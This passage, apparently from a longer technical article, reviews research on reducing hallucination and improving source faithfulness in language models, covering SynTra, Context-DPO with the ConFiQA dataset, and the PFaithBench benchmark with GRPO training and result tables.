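Training a model to stay within its source requires identifying unsupported claims in thousands of answers, which is slow and expensive for real summaries. *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, by Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023), introduces SynTra, a method that avoids this by training the model on an artificial retrieval task, such as picking certain names from a list. A program can check the answers immediately, because any name that isn't on the list is a hallucination.

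SynTra uses an artificial task to train a system message made of vectors instead of words, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The researchers then used this message for three realistic tasks: answering questions from documents, summarising meetings and writing clinical reports. It reduced hallucination in two models with 13 billion parameters. Training the model's weights on the artificial task instead sometimes increased hallucination.

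The learned message works much like a grounding instruction, so SynTra is partly a way of finding a better prompt. A developer still has to include the message with every request.

### Training on faithful and stubborn answers

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) change the model's weights in *Context-DPO*. They built a dataset called ConFiQA from Wikidata facts by having GPT-4 write a true passage about each fact, then replacing the answer with a false one. In one set of passages, the English footballer Bobby Moore is American and Željko Komšić is president of the United States. The question is who is head of state in Moore's country.

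Each training example contains the passages, the question and two answers. The preferred answer follows the passages and ends with Komšić, while the rejected one relies on real facts and ends with Charles III. The model learns through direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which minimises this quantity:

> loss = −log σ(β × [log(preferred answer's probability now ÷ before) − log(rejected answer's probability now ÷ before)])

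"Before" refers to the model before this training, β controls how far the new model may move away from that earlier model, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one reduces the loss to 0.22.

The table shows the share of questions that each model answered from the false passage when the answer depended on a single changed fact. The special prompt presents the passage as somebody's opinion and asks the model to follow it. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the faithful answers but not the rejected ones.

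| Model | Original | Special prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 32.7% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 60.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 58.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

Showing the models only good answers had almost no effect, so the rejected answers seem to be essential. The special prompt helped three models but made Llama 3 slightly less faithful, and Context-DPO did better than the prompt in every comparison.

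The training input contained only the passages and the question, and Bi and colleagues report that the trained models did better without a special prompt. This is fairly close to a test with a neutral prompt, and the results suggest that training can make a model depend less on instructions, at least for short answers that contradict its memory.

Tests for side effects on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often get wrong, showed no harm. Those tests don't cover the most obvious danger, that a model trained to accept false passages will also accept them in use. The training examples always contained an answer, so the models had no practice in saying that one was missing.

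### The same question with and without the answer

A model that always takes its answer from the document can seem faithful if every document it is tested on contains the answer. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, test whether a model recognizes a missing answer by asking it the same question about two nearly identical documents. In one example, the question is when Massachusetts first required children to attend school. The first document mentions compulsory education "in Massachusetts in 1852", and the second omits those words. A faithful model answers "1852" for the first and "I don't know" for the second.

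The collection, PFaithBench, has 3,344 such pairs. Every prompt contained a grounding instruction to answer only from the supplied documents and to reply "I don't know" if they weren't sufficient. Of the 39 open models tested, 35 were more likely to answer without support than to decline needlessly. The table shows a few of them. In the last column, a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly with the first document and refuses with the second.

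| Model | Answered without support | Declined needlessly | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 7.7% | 49.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 57.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning first | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32.1% | 5.6% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning first | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |

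Reasoning before answering made unsupported answers more common for most of the Qwen models. It doubled them for Qwen3.6 but nearly halved them for Qwen3.5 9B, which had the best overall result of all 39 models.

Some of the unsupported answers were correct, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the model used parametric knowledge. Llama models answered 36% of the questions whose document lacked the answer, and they answered 15% of all such questions correctly. Memory probably contributes more than this, because a quarter of the pairs come from documents with false facts. For those pairs, the false answer is scored as correct, so a model that recalls the real fact is marked wrong.

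### Rewarding the right choice

Zhang and colleagues then used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, to train models to distinguish the two kinds of document. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same request, and a judge scores each one. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

| Document | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
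|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Lacks the answer | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose a model is asked who Lena Ortiz is replacing, with the Lyon memo as the source. If three of four answers name somebody and the fourth is "I don't know", the first three each get a reward of −1 and the fourth gets +1, for an average of −0.5. The refusal is 1.5 points above average, so training makes it more likely. An answer that names somebody loses a point even if it happens to be true, which is not the case under the scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues analysed.

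Training Llama 3.1 8B with both versions of each document cut unsupported answers from 48.7% to 13.8% on average, while needless refusals rose from 8.7% to 11.7%. The share of pairs in which the model got both versions right rose from 33.4% to 63.7%. If a made-up answer is as bad as a needless refusal, this training is worthwhile when more than about 8% of questions have no answer in the source. The threshold was 28% for the instruction that Ebrahimzadeh and Salili added for GPT-5 mini, though the models and questions were different.

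The choice of training examples strongly affects what a model learns. In one trial, the documents with an answer all came from a collection of questions that combine several facts, and the documents without one came from a collection of simpler questions. Llama 3.1 8B seems to have learned to recognise the collection instead of checking the document. It answered 63% of the unanswerable questions from the multi-fact collection and declined 62% of the answerable questions from the simpler one. When the researchers swapped the two collections, the errors reversed.

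The balance between the two kinds of document mattered just as much. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B, calculated from the study's separate results.

| Training documents that contain the answer | Answered without support | Declined needlessly | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1% | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 52.8% |
| 50% | 13.1% | 14.5% | 62.2% |
| 75% | 37.4% | 5.8% | 48.8% |
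| 100% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The most worrying result is in the last row, where a model trained only on questions with an answer in the document went on to answer almost every question, even though the prompt still told it to say "I don't know" when the document was insufficient. Ahmed and colleagues found the same pattern with images. Ordinary training on suitable pictures made a model describe missing pictures more often. Context-DPO also trains only on documents that contain an answer, so it might have a similar effect, but its method is different and nobody has tested this.

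Zhang and colleagues conclude that their training doesn't harm a model's general abilities. Llama 3.1 8B's score on a mathematics test rose from 33.4% to 38.0%, which supports this conclusion, but Qwen3 4B's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 34.9% to 31.0%.

The trained models were evaluated only with the grounding instruction, so it is unclear whether the improvement would hold with a neutral prompt. The reward also depends only on the requested answer, so it wouldn't discourage extra remarks, such as one about south-eastern France.
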